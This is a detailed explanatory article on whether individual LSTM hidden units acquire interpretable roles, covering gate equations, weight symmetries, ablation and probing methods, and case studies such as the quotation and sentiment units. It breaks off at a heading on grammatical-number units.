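# Can the hidden units of an LSTM be given a meaning, and how are the units that drive its behaviour found?

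## What is a hidden unit in an LSTM, and what would it mean for it to have a meaning?

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a neural network for sequences such as text, sound or the frames of a game. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the design in 1997, and Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added one of its central parts, the forget gate, in 2000. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), LSTMs were the dominant models for sequence learning from 2011 until transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, began to displace them in 2017.

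An LSTM layer consists of hidden units, usually between several dozen and a few thousand. They are called hidden because their activity is neither the input nor the output of the network. Nobody assigns these units a task. The designer chooses how many there are and how they connect, the weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the outputs are good. It takes experiments on the trained network to find out whether a particular unit stands for something a person could name, such as an open quotation mark or an enemy on the left of the screen.

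### From recurrence to gates

A recurrent network takes in a sequence one element at a time and carries a set of numbers forward from each step to the next. In the simplest version these numbers are the hidden state h, and at step t the network combines the current input x_t with the hidden state of the step before:

h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_(t−1) + b)

W and U are tables of weights, b is a list of constants called biases, and tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The network uses the same weights at every step, so everything it retains of the past has to pass through h. It recomputes h completely each time, which makes long memories hard to train. Training uses gradients, which are derivatives that measure how a small change in each weight affects the error. The effect of an early input on a late error is multiplied by a factor for every step in between, and a factor of 0.5 repeated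 over twenty steps leaves about a millionth of the effect. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed the LSTM to get around this problem, which is called the vanishing gradient.

Their solution gives each unit a second number, the cell state c, which changes by addition. For a single unit the update is:

c_t = f_t c_(t−1) + i_t g_t

h_t = o_t tanh(c_t)

Here f, i and o are the gates, numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate f sets how much of the stored value the unit keeps, the input gate i sets how much it writes of a candidate value g, which lies between −1 and 1, and the output gate o sets how much of the stored value it passes on to the rest of the network. The network recomputes all four at every step from the current input and the previous hidden state of the whole layer. The formula for the forget gate is f_t = σ(w_f · x_t + u_f · h_(t−1) + b_f), where σ maps its argument to a number between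 0 and 1. The other two gates and g have the same form with their own weights, except that g uses tanh in place of σ. The language model that Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* has 650 units in each of its two layers and 650 inputs to each layer, so a single unit has 4 × (650 + 650) = 5,200 incoming weights, not counting biases.

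For example, a unit might store c_(t−1) = 2 when the network computes f = 0.9, i = 0.1, g = −1 and o = 0.5 for the next step. The unit keeps 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and adds 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1, so it now stores c = 1.7. It outputs h = 0.5 × tanh(1.7) ≈ 0.47. The candidate value g was strongly negative, but the input gate i let in only a tenth of it. If the gates had been f = 0 and i = 1, the same candidate would have replaced the stored value, giving c = −1 and h ≈ −0.38. With f = 1 and i = 0, the unit would have kept storing 2 for as long as the gates held those values.

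When the output gate o is 0, the unit passes on nothing, but c persists. *Dive into Deep Learning* points out that a cell can therefore gather information over many steps without affecting the rest of the network, then suddenly affect it when the output gate opens. So a unit's activity is described by two numbers, c and h, and a statement about what the unit "responds to" may be true of c but not of h.

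### The random start

The weights must start at different values before training. If they were equal, all neurons in a layer would perform the same computation, as *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) explains, and a layer of any width would behave like a single neuron. The usual remedy is to draw each weight independently at random. According to its documentation, the LSTM layer in PyTorch, a widely used software library, draws every weight and bias from a uniform distribution between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of hidden units. For 128 units, the range is about ±0.088. *Dive into Deep Learning* instead draws the weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01 and sets the biases to zero.

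A badly chosen scale for the random initial weights can make the numbers overflow or bring learning almost to a halt, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). The recipes for choosing the scale depend only on the sizes of the layers, so they treat all units in a layer alike. A common one, Xavier initialisation, gives each weight a variance of 2/(n_in + n_out), where n_in and n_out count the layer's inputs and outputs.

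All units of a layer are therefore statistically alike before training. Swapping the labels of units 17 and 90 gives a network that the random draw of initial weights was equally likely to produce. The draw does make the units differ, and how they differ depends on the seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run. Even in a trained network, a unit's index carries no information, because exchanging two units along with all their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the outputs unchanged. How training changes the initial differences between units has to be determined empirically.

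Other architectures fix something about a unit in advance. In a convolutional layer, the standard kind for images, each unit receives input from only one small patch. A claim such as "this unit concerns the upper left corner" is therefore true both before and after training, though the design doesn't determine what pattern there will excite the unit. *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes agents that have both convolutional units, each with a block of 5 × 5 × 4 weights, and 128 LSTM units. An ordinary LSTM unit receives connections from every input to its layer and every unit in it, so any restriction on what it takes in has to come from training.

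### Three claims in one phrase

"This unit means X" can be a claim about selectivity, a causal role or a mechanism, and people often treat evidence for one of these as if it established another.

The weakest claim is that a unit is selective for X, meaning that its activity varies with X. This can be established by observing the network without intervening on it. The agents just mentioned judged the direction of motion in a display. To measure selectivity, the researchers regressed each convolutional unit's mean activity on the strength of the motion, separately for leftward and rightward motion, and counted the unit as selective for a direction if the fit was significant at p < 0.05. About 63% of the units were selective for both directions, 7.5% only for rightward motion, 4.2% only for leftward motion, and 25% for neither. At that threshold, about one unrelated unit in twenty passes each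 regression by chance, so the smaller figures deserve caution.

To show that a unit has a causal role, researchers must intervene on its activity and find that this changes what the network does about X. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between correlation and causal role with refusal, where a chatbot declines a harmful request. If refusal correlates with a layer's activity, researchers can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it, since an earlier layer could be driving both. If replacing the layer's activity changes how often the chatbot refuses, they can conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions of the test. They still don't know whether the same edit would have changed the answer to one particular prompt, and according to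 the paper, they mostly cannot verify this without controlled supervision.

The third claim is that the weights show how the unit computes X and how the network uses the result. If an LSTM unit tracks whether a quotation is open, for example, its incoming weights should open its input gate at quotation marks, close it elsewhere, and hold its forget gate near 1 in between. Its outgoing weights should make a closing mark more probable while the stored value is high. An intervention alone does not supply such an account. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a zebra finch, whose singing is disrupted at once when one region of its brain is briefly silenced, but recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had upset the circuits downstream, so its effect was a poor guide to what the region itself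 does. Hu and colleagues call the result of a successful intervention "causal relevance" and reserve "causal role" for the operation a component performs, which is part of the mechanism that the third claim describes.

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use a finer scale, with six levels of claim about a feature (a property that a network represents), from its presence in the activity to an explanation of the computation. Three levels are mostly enough for single LSTM units, and few units have been shown to meet the highest of the three. The best-known examples are the units for grammatical number that Lakretz and colleagues found.

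A unit can be perfectly selective for a feature and still have almost no effect on the model's behaviour. In a hypothetical language model, one unit's cell state is about 1.5 inside quotations and about −1.5 outside them, without exception over a million characters. But its output gate never rises above 0.001, so its h stays within a thousandth of zero, while other units pass on values close to 1 or −1. If the unit's cell state were set to zero or reversed in sign, the model would close its quotations just as before, because the output depends on other units that carry the same information. The unit could have come to track quotations because it takes in the hidden state of the whole layer, so a signal that other units carry can reach it too. With its output gate shut, hardly any gradient reaches the unit, so training has little means of changing it.

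Real networks contain less extreme cases. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a unit in a language model that separates function words, such as "the" and "of", from content words. Removing the unit's contribution shifted the model's predictions of the next token by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount. But removing the distinction from all the units that carried it, by deleting a whole direction in the layer's activity, did 148 times the damage of deleting a random direction of the same size. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) studied images corrupted by speckle, a grainy kind of noise. It found 36 neurons whose activity followed the noise, but restoring these neurons did not improve the reconstructed image.

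None of these networks is an LSTM, and selective units can still matter. Hu and colleagues report that selectivity has been a poor predictor of a unit's importance in image networks, but that some readable units there did change behaviour when researchers manipulated them. Selectivity seems best treated as a reason to test a unit. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) similarly argues that work on transformers that only describes when a feature is active yields "candidates rather than findings".

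### Ablation, attribution and probes

Ablation replaces the activity of one or more units with an uninformative value, such as zero, and measures how the model's behaviour changes. For example, Lakretz and colleagues fixed each unit of their language model at zero in turn and repeated the grammar tests.

Gradient-based attribution uses derivatives to score each unit by how a small change in its activity would change a chosen output. One simple score is the unit's activity multiplied by the derivative, so a unit with activity 0.47 and derivative 2 scores 0.94. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) uses this score to estimate the effect of setting a neuron to zero.

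A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the activity of one or more of the network's units. A good score shows that the information is present in that activity, but not that the network uses it.

Probes give evidence about a unit's selectivity, and ablation gives evidence about its causal role. Attribution estimates the effect of an intervention with little computation. The estimate can be wrong, so researchers often use it to rank units and then intervene on the top ones. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks neurons by attribution, then replaces the activity of the top 0.1% to see whether accuracy falls.

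Knowing which units drive a behaviour would let people monitor those units or change them. Shi and colleagues review applications that include monitoring, steering and editing, and steering and editing will fail on a unit that merely correlates with the behaviour. Looking inside the network can also show whether a model reaches right answers in the wrong way. For example, a language model may choose the correct verb form because it follows the structure of the sentence, or because it makes the verb agree with the first noun. The two methods give the same answer on most sentences, and examining the units can reveal which one the model uses before an unusual sentence does.

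## Does a random start leave the units without fixed roles after training?

LSTM units can have definite roles after training even though their weights start out random. Before training, no unit in a layer is marked out for a particular role, so nobody can predict which unit will take on which one. Some argue that this makes it arbitrary to call unit 17 "the quotation unit", but the label describes the role the unit has by the end of training.

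After a random start, a unit can still have a fixed role within one trained network, meaning that it plays the same role whenever that network runs. But because of symmetries in the LSTM's equations, there is no realistic hope that the same unit will play that role across training runs with different seeds.

### Reordering units and reversing signs

Swapping two units of an LSTM layer along with their weights leaves the outputs unchanged, so the layer's H units can be arranged in any of H! orders without affecting the function. To swap units 17 and 90, one exchanges rows 17 and 90 in every table of input weights, recurrent weights and biases, and columns 17 and 90 in every table that multiplies the layer's hidden state, including the layer's own recurrent tables. *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2024) counts twelve sets of weights whose rows must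 be exchanged, three for each gate and three for the candidate g. *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) gives the general rule for recurrent networks that the rows and columns of the recurrent weights must undergo the same permutation. Every unit then adds up the same numbers as before in a different order. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) notes that the symmetry does not depend on the activation function, so it holds for both the gates and tanh. A layer of 128 units has about 4 × 10^215 equivalent orderings.

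Training preserves this symmetry. If the random draw had swapped the initial weights of units 17 and 90, training on the same data would have produced the same network with those two units swapped. A role that ends up on a single unit is therefore equally likely to end up on any of them, and the probability that two seeds put it at the same index is 1/H. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) searched LSTM translation models with 500 units per layer for the unit that best indicates whether a word is inside parentheses, quotation marks or brackets. In three English-to-Spanish models, it was unit 232, unit 208 and unit 47 respectively.

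The sign of a unit's activity is as arbitrary as its index. Suppose we multiply all the weights and the bias that produce a unit's candidate value g by −1. Since tanh(−a) = −tanh(a), g changes sign. The gates only scale values, so the stored value c and the output h change sign too. If we then multiply every weight applied to this unit's h by −1, including those that feed back into the gates, the two reversals cancel and the network's outputs don't change.

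In the previous section's numerical example, a unit went from a stored value of 2 to c = 1.7 and h ≈ 0.47. Its mirror image starts from −2, keeps nine tenths of that, adds a tenth of g = +1, and arrives at c = −1.7 and h ≈ −0.47. If another unit applies a weight of 3 to the original's output, it applies a weight of −3 to the mirror image's, and receives 1.41 in both cases.

Gates do not have this freedom. Reversing the sign of a gate's weights turns σ(a) into 1 − σ(a), so a forget gate of 0.9 becomes one of 0.1. In a feedforward network, which has no loops, a bias in the next layer can compensate for this change. No added constant can do so in an LSTM, because the gate multiplies a stored value.

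So a unit that is positive inside quotations has the same role as one that is negative inside them. Unsurprisingly, reproductions of a well-known sentiment unit have found it with its sign reversed. Comparisons of units between networks should therefore use the absolute value of the correlation.

### Why a unit is more than an arbitrary coordinate

Reordering units or reversing their signs changes a unit's label, but a unit that tracks quotations still tracks them, so a single unit can still carry a meaning. A rotation would be more serious because it mixes what the units store. For example, one unit might store a, which tracks whether a quotation is open, and another might store b, which tracks the position in the line. If a network that stored (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2 in these units could always compute the same function, then every network with readable units would have countless equivalents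 with unreadable ones, and there would be little reason to expect training to produce a readable version.

That is the situation in a linear recurrent network, which has no gates and no tanh:

h_t = W x_t + U h_(t−1), with output y_t = V h_t

In a linear recurrent network with input weights W, recurrent weights U and output weights V, we can replace W with RW, U with RUR⁻¹ and V with VR⁻¹ for any invertible matrix R. The hidden state then becomes Rh_t at every step, but the output is unchanged, because VR⁻¹Rh_t = Vh_t. Since R can be a rotation or any other invertible matrix, the network's individual units are an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

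*Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs* (Ger and Barak, 2026) analyses linear networks whose weights are set by four lists, each with one number per unit. The lists are the input weights m, the readout weights z, and two lists u and v whose products u_i v_j form the table of recurrent weights. The network's function depends only on the averages, over all units, of the four products z·m, z·u, v·m and v·u. Applying the same rotation to all four lists leaves these averages unchanged. In a network of 1,000 units with weights of similar size, each unit contributes about a thousandth of each average, so the function hardly depends on any one unit.

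LSTM gates remove this freedom, because each gate multiplies only the stored value of its own unit. Suppose two units store a = 1 and b = 3, and the network keeps a and erases b with forget gates of 1 and 0. The stored pair goes from (1, 3) to (1, 0). In the rotated version, the units hold (1 + 3)/√2 ≈ 2.83 and (3 − 1)/√2 ≈ 1.41. After the same step they should hold (1 + 0)/√2 ≈ 0.71 and (0 − 1)/√2 ≈ −0.71. The first unit would need a forget gate of 0.25, and the second would need one of −0.5. Gates cannot be negative, so the rotated network cannot use its forget gates to erase b and keep a.

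The tanh function has a similar effect, and there are proofs for feedforward tanh networks. *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019) recounts Charles Fefferman's theorem that, under certain assumptions, two such networks compute the same function only if one can be turned into the other by reordering units and changing signs. *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso* (2020) states the same for networks with one hidden layer and one output. These theorems do not cover LSTMs, but they show that a nonlinearity acting on each unit separately can be enough to make the units special.

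If an LSTM must hold a quantity a for twenty steps while rewriting another quantity b at each step, the natural solution is to store them on separate units with separate forget gates. Gates therefore allow single units to have roles, and may even favour this for quantities with their own timing.

However, this doesn't guarantee fixed roles. The weight matrices on either side of the hidden units are full, so a quantity can reach the output through a weighted sum of forty units as easily as through one. Rotation can also be almost unobstructed within a group of units that always have the same gate values and have small activations. Each gate then multiplies the whole group by one number, which commutes with any rotation within the group, and tanh is almost linear for small values (tanh(0.1) ≈ 0.0997). Quantities that the network stores and drops together, at low amplitude, could therefore mix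 across units with almost no effect on the network's output.

### What training adds to the random weights

If training overwrote the initial weights completely, the random start would matter only as a lottery over indices. In the networks that Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, examined, it does nothing of the kind. They wrote the recurrent weights after training as W = W₀ + ΔW, the random start plus the change. Their main experiments used tanh networks of 256 units without gates, and three tasks from neuroscience:

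- remembering the sign of the last pulse on each of two input channels;
- judging whether one of two noisy signals is positive or negative on average, where a context input indicates which signal counts;
- comparing the sizes of two pulses separated by a delay.

Nothing in the training restricted ΔW, which has 256 × 256 = 65,536 entries. It nevertheless came out with a low rank, meaning that a few simple patterns were enough to describe it. The simplest pattern is a table of rank one, in which every entry is a product p_i q_j. With p = (1, 2, −1) and q = (1, 0, 2), the table is:

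| | from unit 1 | from unit 2 | from unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| to unit 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| to unit 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| to unit 3 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

If the activity of the three units is (0.5, 0.3, 0.1), its match with q is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, and the table returns 0.7 × p = (0.7, 1.4, −0.7). For any other activity, it also returns a multiple of p. A change of rank one therefore adds a single channel to the network, which measures how far the activity matches q and pushes the activity along p by that amount. A change of rank 10 adds ten such channels. In a network of 256 units, it takes 10 × (256 + 256) = 5,120 numbers to describe.

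To find out how many channels the networks used, Schuessler and colleagues kept W₀, cut ΔW down to its strongest components, and measured the error. When the recurrent weights started at zero, two components were enough for the pulse-memory task, four for the context task and six for the comparison task. With random initial weights, the networks needed between two and ten components to bring the error below 5% of its starting value.

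They explain the low rank with a linear network that has to turn a constant input into a target output. At the start of training, the gradient is the outer product of two vectors, one derived from the readout weights and one from the input weights. The first change to the recurrent weights therefore has rank one, even though the initial weights W₀ have full rank. This rank-one component grows in proportion to training time. A second component at first grows only with the cube of training time, and the network learns the task before this component could matter.

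Training fitted ΔW to the particular random values in W₀. When the researchers shuffled the entries of W₀ after training and left ΔW alone, performance collapsed, except where the initial weights had been very weak. Random initial weights also made learning faster, up to a strength at which the activity became chaotic. In the linear model, the approximate theory gives a learning time proportional to (1 − g²)², where g is the strength of the initial weights, so learning at g = 0.6 takes about 41% of the time it takes from zero.

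The same study includes an LSTM, with two layers of 256 units, trained to judge whether film reviews are positive. Here too the final weights were mostly the initial ones. Adding a change of rank 10 to the initial weights W₀ was enough to reach the final accuracy, whereas truncating the whole weight tables took more than half of the full rank to get close. This is one LSTM on one task, and the explanation of the low rank comes from a linear network in the limit of infinite size. *Low Tensor Rank Learning of Neural Dynamics* (Pellegrino, Cayco-Gajic and Chadwick, 2023) extends the theory to finite, nonlinear recurrent networks by giving upper bounds on the rank. It also reports that the weights can stay within the same few dimensions throughout learning.

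Low rank makes the effect of training simpler than the number of weights suggests, which should make it easier to understand, but it doesn't guarantee that single units have a meaning. The rank is the number of channels, and each channel can involve one unit or many. A rank-one change has a single channel, which writes to a single unit if the list p has one large entry, and to a distributed code if p has 256 moderate entries. The large random part of the weights also remains after training, so a unit's weights never reflect training alone. Some selectivity may be left over from the random draw, since even untrained networks contain selective units.

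Ger and Barak found that the random starting weights can have a permanent effect on every unit. In their linear networks, gradient descent with very small steps conserves a table of quantities. Each number on its diagonal belongs to one unit and equals the sum of the squares of the unit's outgoing weights minus the sum of the squares of its incoming ones. If that difference is 0.3 for a unit at the start, it is still 0.3 after training, whatever the task. Adding noise to the training targets breaks this rule, and it need not hold in nonlinear networks.

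They also built two networks with different wiring but the same hidden dynamics and the same outputs, even under noisy inputs. The difference showed only when both networks continued learning and one of them got stuck on a plateau for a while. Claims about mechanism therefore need caution, because recordings of a network's behaviour and dynamics may not be enough to determine how it is wired.

### Do other seeds produce the same roles?

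Since indices carry no information, researchers looking for the same role in two networks must match units by their activity. They run both networks on the same text, correlate every unit of one with every unit of the other, and take the best match. Bau and colleagues did this with 18 LSTM models, three for each of five target languages and three that copied English. Each model within a group trained on a different set of 500,000 sentences from United Nations documents. A unit's score was its highest absolute correlation with any unit of any other model.

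The units with close counterparts mattered most. In an English–Spanish model, setting the 50 highest-scoring of 500 units to zero lowered the BLEU score, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, by 15 to 20 points. Setting the 50 lowest-scoring units to zero lowered it by 2 to 3 points.

In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), an overlapping team, repeated the test with models that had identical settings but different data and initial weights. Removing the top 50 units, 2.5% of the total, again lowered the score by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 0.5. An LSTM language model showed the same trend. To check whether the method merely picks out the most active units, the team also ranked units by how much their activity varied and by how far it lay from the mean. These rankings shared less than 10% of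 their top 50 with the ranking by counterparts, and removing units in their order did less damage.

Dalvi and colleagues' formula keeps the sign of the correlation, so it can miss a counterpart whose sign is reversed, which the sign symmetry allows. With three models, each unit has a possible counterpart in each of the other two. If signs fall at random, both counterparts will be reversed in a quarter of cases, and the method will overlook a unit that all three models share. The models may therefore share more units than the ranking suggests.

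Roles that recur across models were not always concentrated in one unit. Bau and colleagues report how well the best and second-best units in each of 15 translation models detect words inside parentheses, measured by F1 score, where 1 is perfect. In 13 of the models, the best unit scored between 0.54 and 0.76 and the second-best at most 0.44. In the other two, one English–French and one English–Arabic, the top two units both scored about 0.37. Although the models had the same architecture and were trained on the same kind of task, the role was concentrated in one unit in most of them and apparently spread across more than one in the other two.

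Some roles are also spread over more units than others. Dalvi and colleagues trained probes on the units and counted how many units carried the top quarter of each probe's weight. The names of months took only a couple of units, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took several dozen each. Combinations of units can also matter more than individual units. Bau and colleagues removed the five directions in activity that their English–Spanish model shared most strongly with other models, and its translations lost about 15 BLEU points, nearly as much as when they removed fifty individual units.

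For verb tense, they picked a unit in an English–Arabic model and looked for its closest counterpart in each of the other models. The correlations ranged from −0.69 to 0.66, as one would expect if signs are arbitrary. Surprisingly, the sign was the same for all models with the same target language. It was positive for Spanish and negative for French, Russian and Chinese. If each sign were an independent coin toss, a grouping this consistent would occur about once in 2,000 times. Perhaps the models for one language had more in common than the task, or perhaps the language itself makes one sign more likely.

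Neither study measures what share of LSTM units recurs across models. The models differed in training data as well as in seed, and the best of thousands of correlations will be fairly high by luck alone. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems, though in transformers. It compares five GPT-2 language models that were trained on the same data and differed only in seed. Its baseline is the best match among random mixtures of each layer's neurons (in effect, a random rotation). A neuron counts as universal if its correlation with its best match among real neurons exceeds the baseline by more than 0.5 on average.

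In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed, and in the small model 4.16% did. Most of these universal neurons had a clear interpretation, such as firing after a comma or in medical texts. They matched much better than the baseline's random mixtures of neurons would have, so their individual coordinates are special, and rotating the coordinates would weaken the match. The method found no such evidence for the great majority of neurons.

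The percentages depend heavily on the threshold. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, found that three quarters of the way through training, 11.3% of neurons in the small model were above a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% above 0.5 and 2.4% above 0.6. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint still were at the next, so neurons tend to keep their roles. Zeroing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions considerably, while zeroing all the others changed them very little. That would make about 94% of the model's neurons nearly dispensable, which is surprising enough to call for a replication.

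Work on solution degeneracy, the tendency of networks with equal performance to solve a task differently inside, helps explain why single units seldom recur across trained networks. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) studied 3,400 recurrent networks without gates on four tasks of memory, timing and navigation. They trained 50 networks for each condition and compared their weights, the paths of their hidden activity over time, and their behaviour on sequences twice as long as those seen in training.

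Harder tasks made the activity of different networks more alike and their weights less alike. Huang and Rajan link this to how far the weights move during training. A network can solve an easy task with the random features it started with, but a hard task requires new features, so the weights move further from their various starting points and end up more scattered. Wider networks were more alike in all three respects when the strength of feature learning was held constant, and so were networks trained with a penalty that favours sparse or low-rank weights.

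Their measure of distance between weights allows for reordered units but, as they describe it, not for reversed signs. Sign reversals also leave a tanh network's function unchanged, so part of the scatter could come from these differences alone. It is also unclear how much carries over to LSTMs, where gates restrict what the units can exchange. But if the pattern holds there, two LSTMs may well perform the same computation with differently connected units, and a researcher who compares them unit by unit would see less agreement than there is.

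Sometimes the computation itself differs between networks trained on the same task. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found a few distinct types of solution for each task it examined, and in a two-neuron network it traced the type back to the initial weights. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) penalised each new network for activity that could be predicted from earlier networks, in order to find solutions that ordinary training misses. The resulting networks tended to carry information in changing patterns of activity rather than in stable states, and some performed better under difficult, unfamiliar conditions. A unit with a steady role, such as "on while the quotation is open", would be hard to find in such a network, even though the network's outputs would be just as good.

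Studying one trained network is therefore enough to establish what its own unit 232 does, but a general claim, such as that translation LSTMs develop a parentheses unit, requires studying several. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that structurally different networks produced the same behaviour, and likewise concludes that only comparing independent runs can separate the robust features of a mechanism from those that arose by chance in one run.

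## Have single LSTM units been given a meaning that survived testing?

A few have, and the strongest case is a pair of units in an English language model, one for singular subjects and one for plural ones. Removing either unit reduces the model to near guesswork on the sentences that depend on it, and the weights show how the pair works. Two better-known examples, the quotation unit and the sentiment unit, have less evidence behind them. The study that found the quotation unit did not include an ablation of it, and the main critique of the sentiment unit tested where sentiment can be read from the model, not what the model uses.

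### Quotes, brackets and line length

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character in Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and the source code of the Linux kernel (about 6.2 million). Their best LSTMs had two or three layers of 512 units.

They looked for meaning by eye, printing a passage of text for each unit and colouring every character according to tanh(c), from red at −1 to blue at +1. A unit that tracks quotations shows up as a block of one colour between the quotation marks. In the Tolstoy network, one unit's value started high on each line and fell with every character until the next line break, so it indicated the position in the line. Other units switched on inside quotations, inside comments in the code, or inside the parentheses after an "if", and one grew stronger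 as the code became more deeply indented.

The quotation unit stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters. This is surprising because training passed gradients back through only 100 characters, so the network never received a direct signal about dependencies longer than that. Karpathy and his co-authors suggest that such units first develop on short quotations and then work on longer ones too. That is plausible for an LSTM, since a rule such as "hold the value until the closing mark" doesn't depend on length. But to keep half of a stored value for 230 steps without refreshing it, the forget gate has to average about 0.997.

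Karpathy and colleagues counted how often each gate in their networks was above 0.9 or below 0.1. Several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, but they found no output gate that was consistently open or shut. These networks therefore did not contain the extreme case imagined earlier, a unit that tracks quotations perfectly behind a closed output gate.

The paper gives no figure for the share of units that could be interpreted. Karpathy informally estimated about 5%, or about 77 units in a network of 1,536. Any such figure depends on what the observer thinks to look for, because a unit that tracks a property without an everyday name will look like noise. A unit may also track quotations in one passage and do something else in the next.

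This study did not ablate any units, so it establishes only that they were selective. Indirect evidence suggests that the networks used such information. The LSTMs predicted closing brackets and line breaks much better than a statistical model that could see only the last 20 characters. For closing braces in the code, their advantage grew as the distance from the opening brace increased to about 60 characters, then slowly shrank. The networks were clearly keeping track of open brackets over dozens of characters, but they could have done so with the units highlighted in the study, a pattern over many other units, or both.

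### The sentiment unit

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, reported a unit with a more abstract meaning. Their network was a single layer of 4,096 units in a multiplicative LSTM, a variant in which the current input also alters the recurrent weights. They trained it for about a month on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, solely to predict the next byte (roughly one character), without labels for whether a review was favourable.

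To see what the network had learned, the researchers ran it over reviews labelled as favourable or unfavourable and recorded the final cell state of every unit. They then trained a probe to predict the labels from these values, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero, and one unit stood out. After the network had read film reviews from IMDB, this unit's values fell into two well-separated groups, one for favourable reviews and one for unfavourable ones. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a probe that used all 4,096 units.

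This small gap shows only that the other units add little to what the sentiment unit already provides. Each of them could hold much of the same information, and adding them would still improve the accuracy very little. The gap therefore does not establish what Radford and colleagues concluded from it, that almost everything the model retains about sentiment is in the value of that one unit.

Donnelly and Roegiest tested this in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019) by deleting the unit from the probe's inputs. They used the weights Radford's team had released and four sets of reviews: SST and MR (short film reviews), CR (product reviews) and IMDB (much longer reviews). The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

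| Units available to the probe | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the unit lowered accuracy by about half a point on three of the sets. On SST, accuracy rose by 0.11 points, or about one review in 900, which is too little to support the suggestion that the unit hurts performance. Of 1,000 probes, each trained on 100 randomly chosen units, most were more accurate than the sentiment unit alone. Deleting units in order of their weight in the full probe, highest first, did not reduce accuracy to the sentiment unit's level until only about 100 units remained.

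These results refute the claim that nearly all the information about sentiment is in one unit, but they don't show that the unit is unimportant to the language model. Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new probe after each deletion, so the probe could use other units that carry the same information. They didn't change the language model, and nobody measured whether its predictions would get worse without the unit.

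The comparison with 100 random units is also weaker evidence against the sentiment unit than it looks, because it compares a hundred inputs with one. Suppose each of the 100 units classifies only 55% of reviews correctly on its own. If their errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the sum of their signals has ten times the signal-to-noise ratio of a single unit, and a threshold on that sum classifies about 90% of reviews correctly. That would beat the sentiment unit's 88.52% on SST, even though the sentiment unit is far more informative than any of the 100. Real units have correlated errors, so the true calculation is more complicated.

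Donnelly and Roegiest also compared the units one at a time, which is fairer. They found other single units that rivalled the sentiment unit, along with many that were nearly useless. The sentiment unit is therefore an unusually good indicator of sentiment, but probably not the only one.

Radford and colleagues had already tested more directly whether the model uses the sentiment unit. They held the unit at 1 or −1 while the model wrote reviews. At 1, the model produced praise, such as a recommendation of a well-fitting pair of trousers. At −1, it produced complaints about broken or useless products, but these were less consistent, and some included favourable sentences. The researchers suggest that this is because the training data contained more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

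So the unit can influence what the model writes, which is more than anyone had shown for the quotation unit. But the evidence consists of printed samples, with no count of how many reviews came out as intended and no comparison with holding other units at extreme values. The samples show that the unit can push the text in one direction, but not that the model needs it to keep a consistent tone. Other units might keep the tone consistent if this one were fixed at zero. Radford's result is therefore compatible with the critique, because a unit can steer the output even when the same information is available elsewhere.

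The label "sentiment" may also be too broad. Radford and colleagues describe the unit as a running estimate of the *local* sentiment in a review. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test review, the accuracy of the full probe fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to chance. Adding "Terrible" reduced it to 72.16%. When they instead gave the probe each unit's average over the whole review, accuracy stayed at about 89% in both cases. This test involved all the units, but the sentiment unit has an unusually large weight in the probe, and the results are consistent with a unit that tracks the tone of the last few words.

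The sentiment unit does reappear when the model is retrained. Donnelly and Roegiest found one after training the model from scratch, as Nvidia had in an earlier reproduction, both times with the sign reversal mentioned earlier.

### Two units for grammatical number

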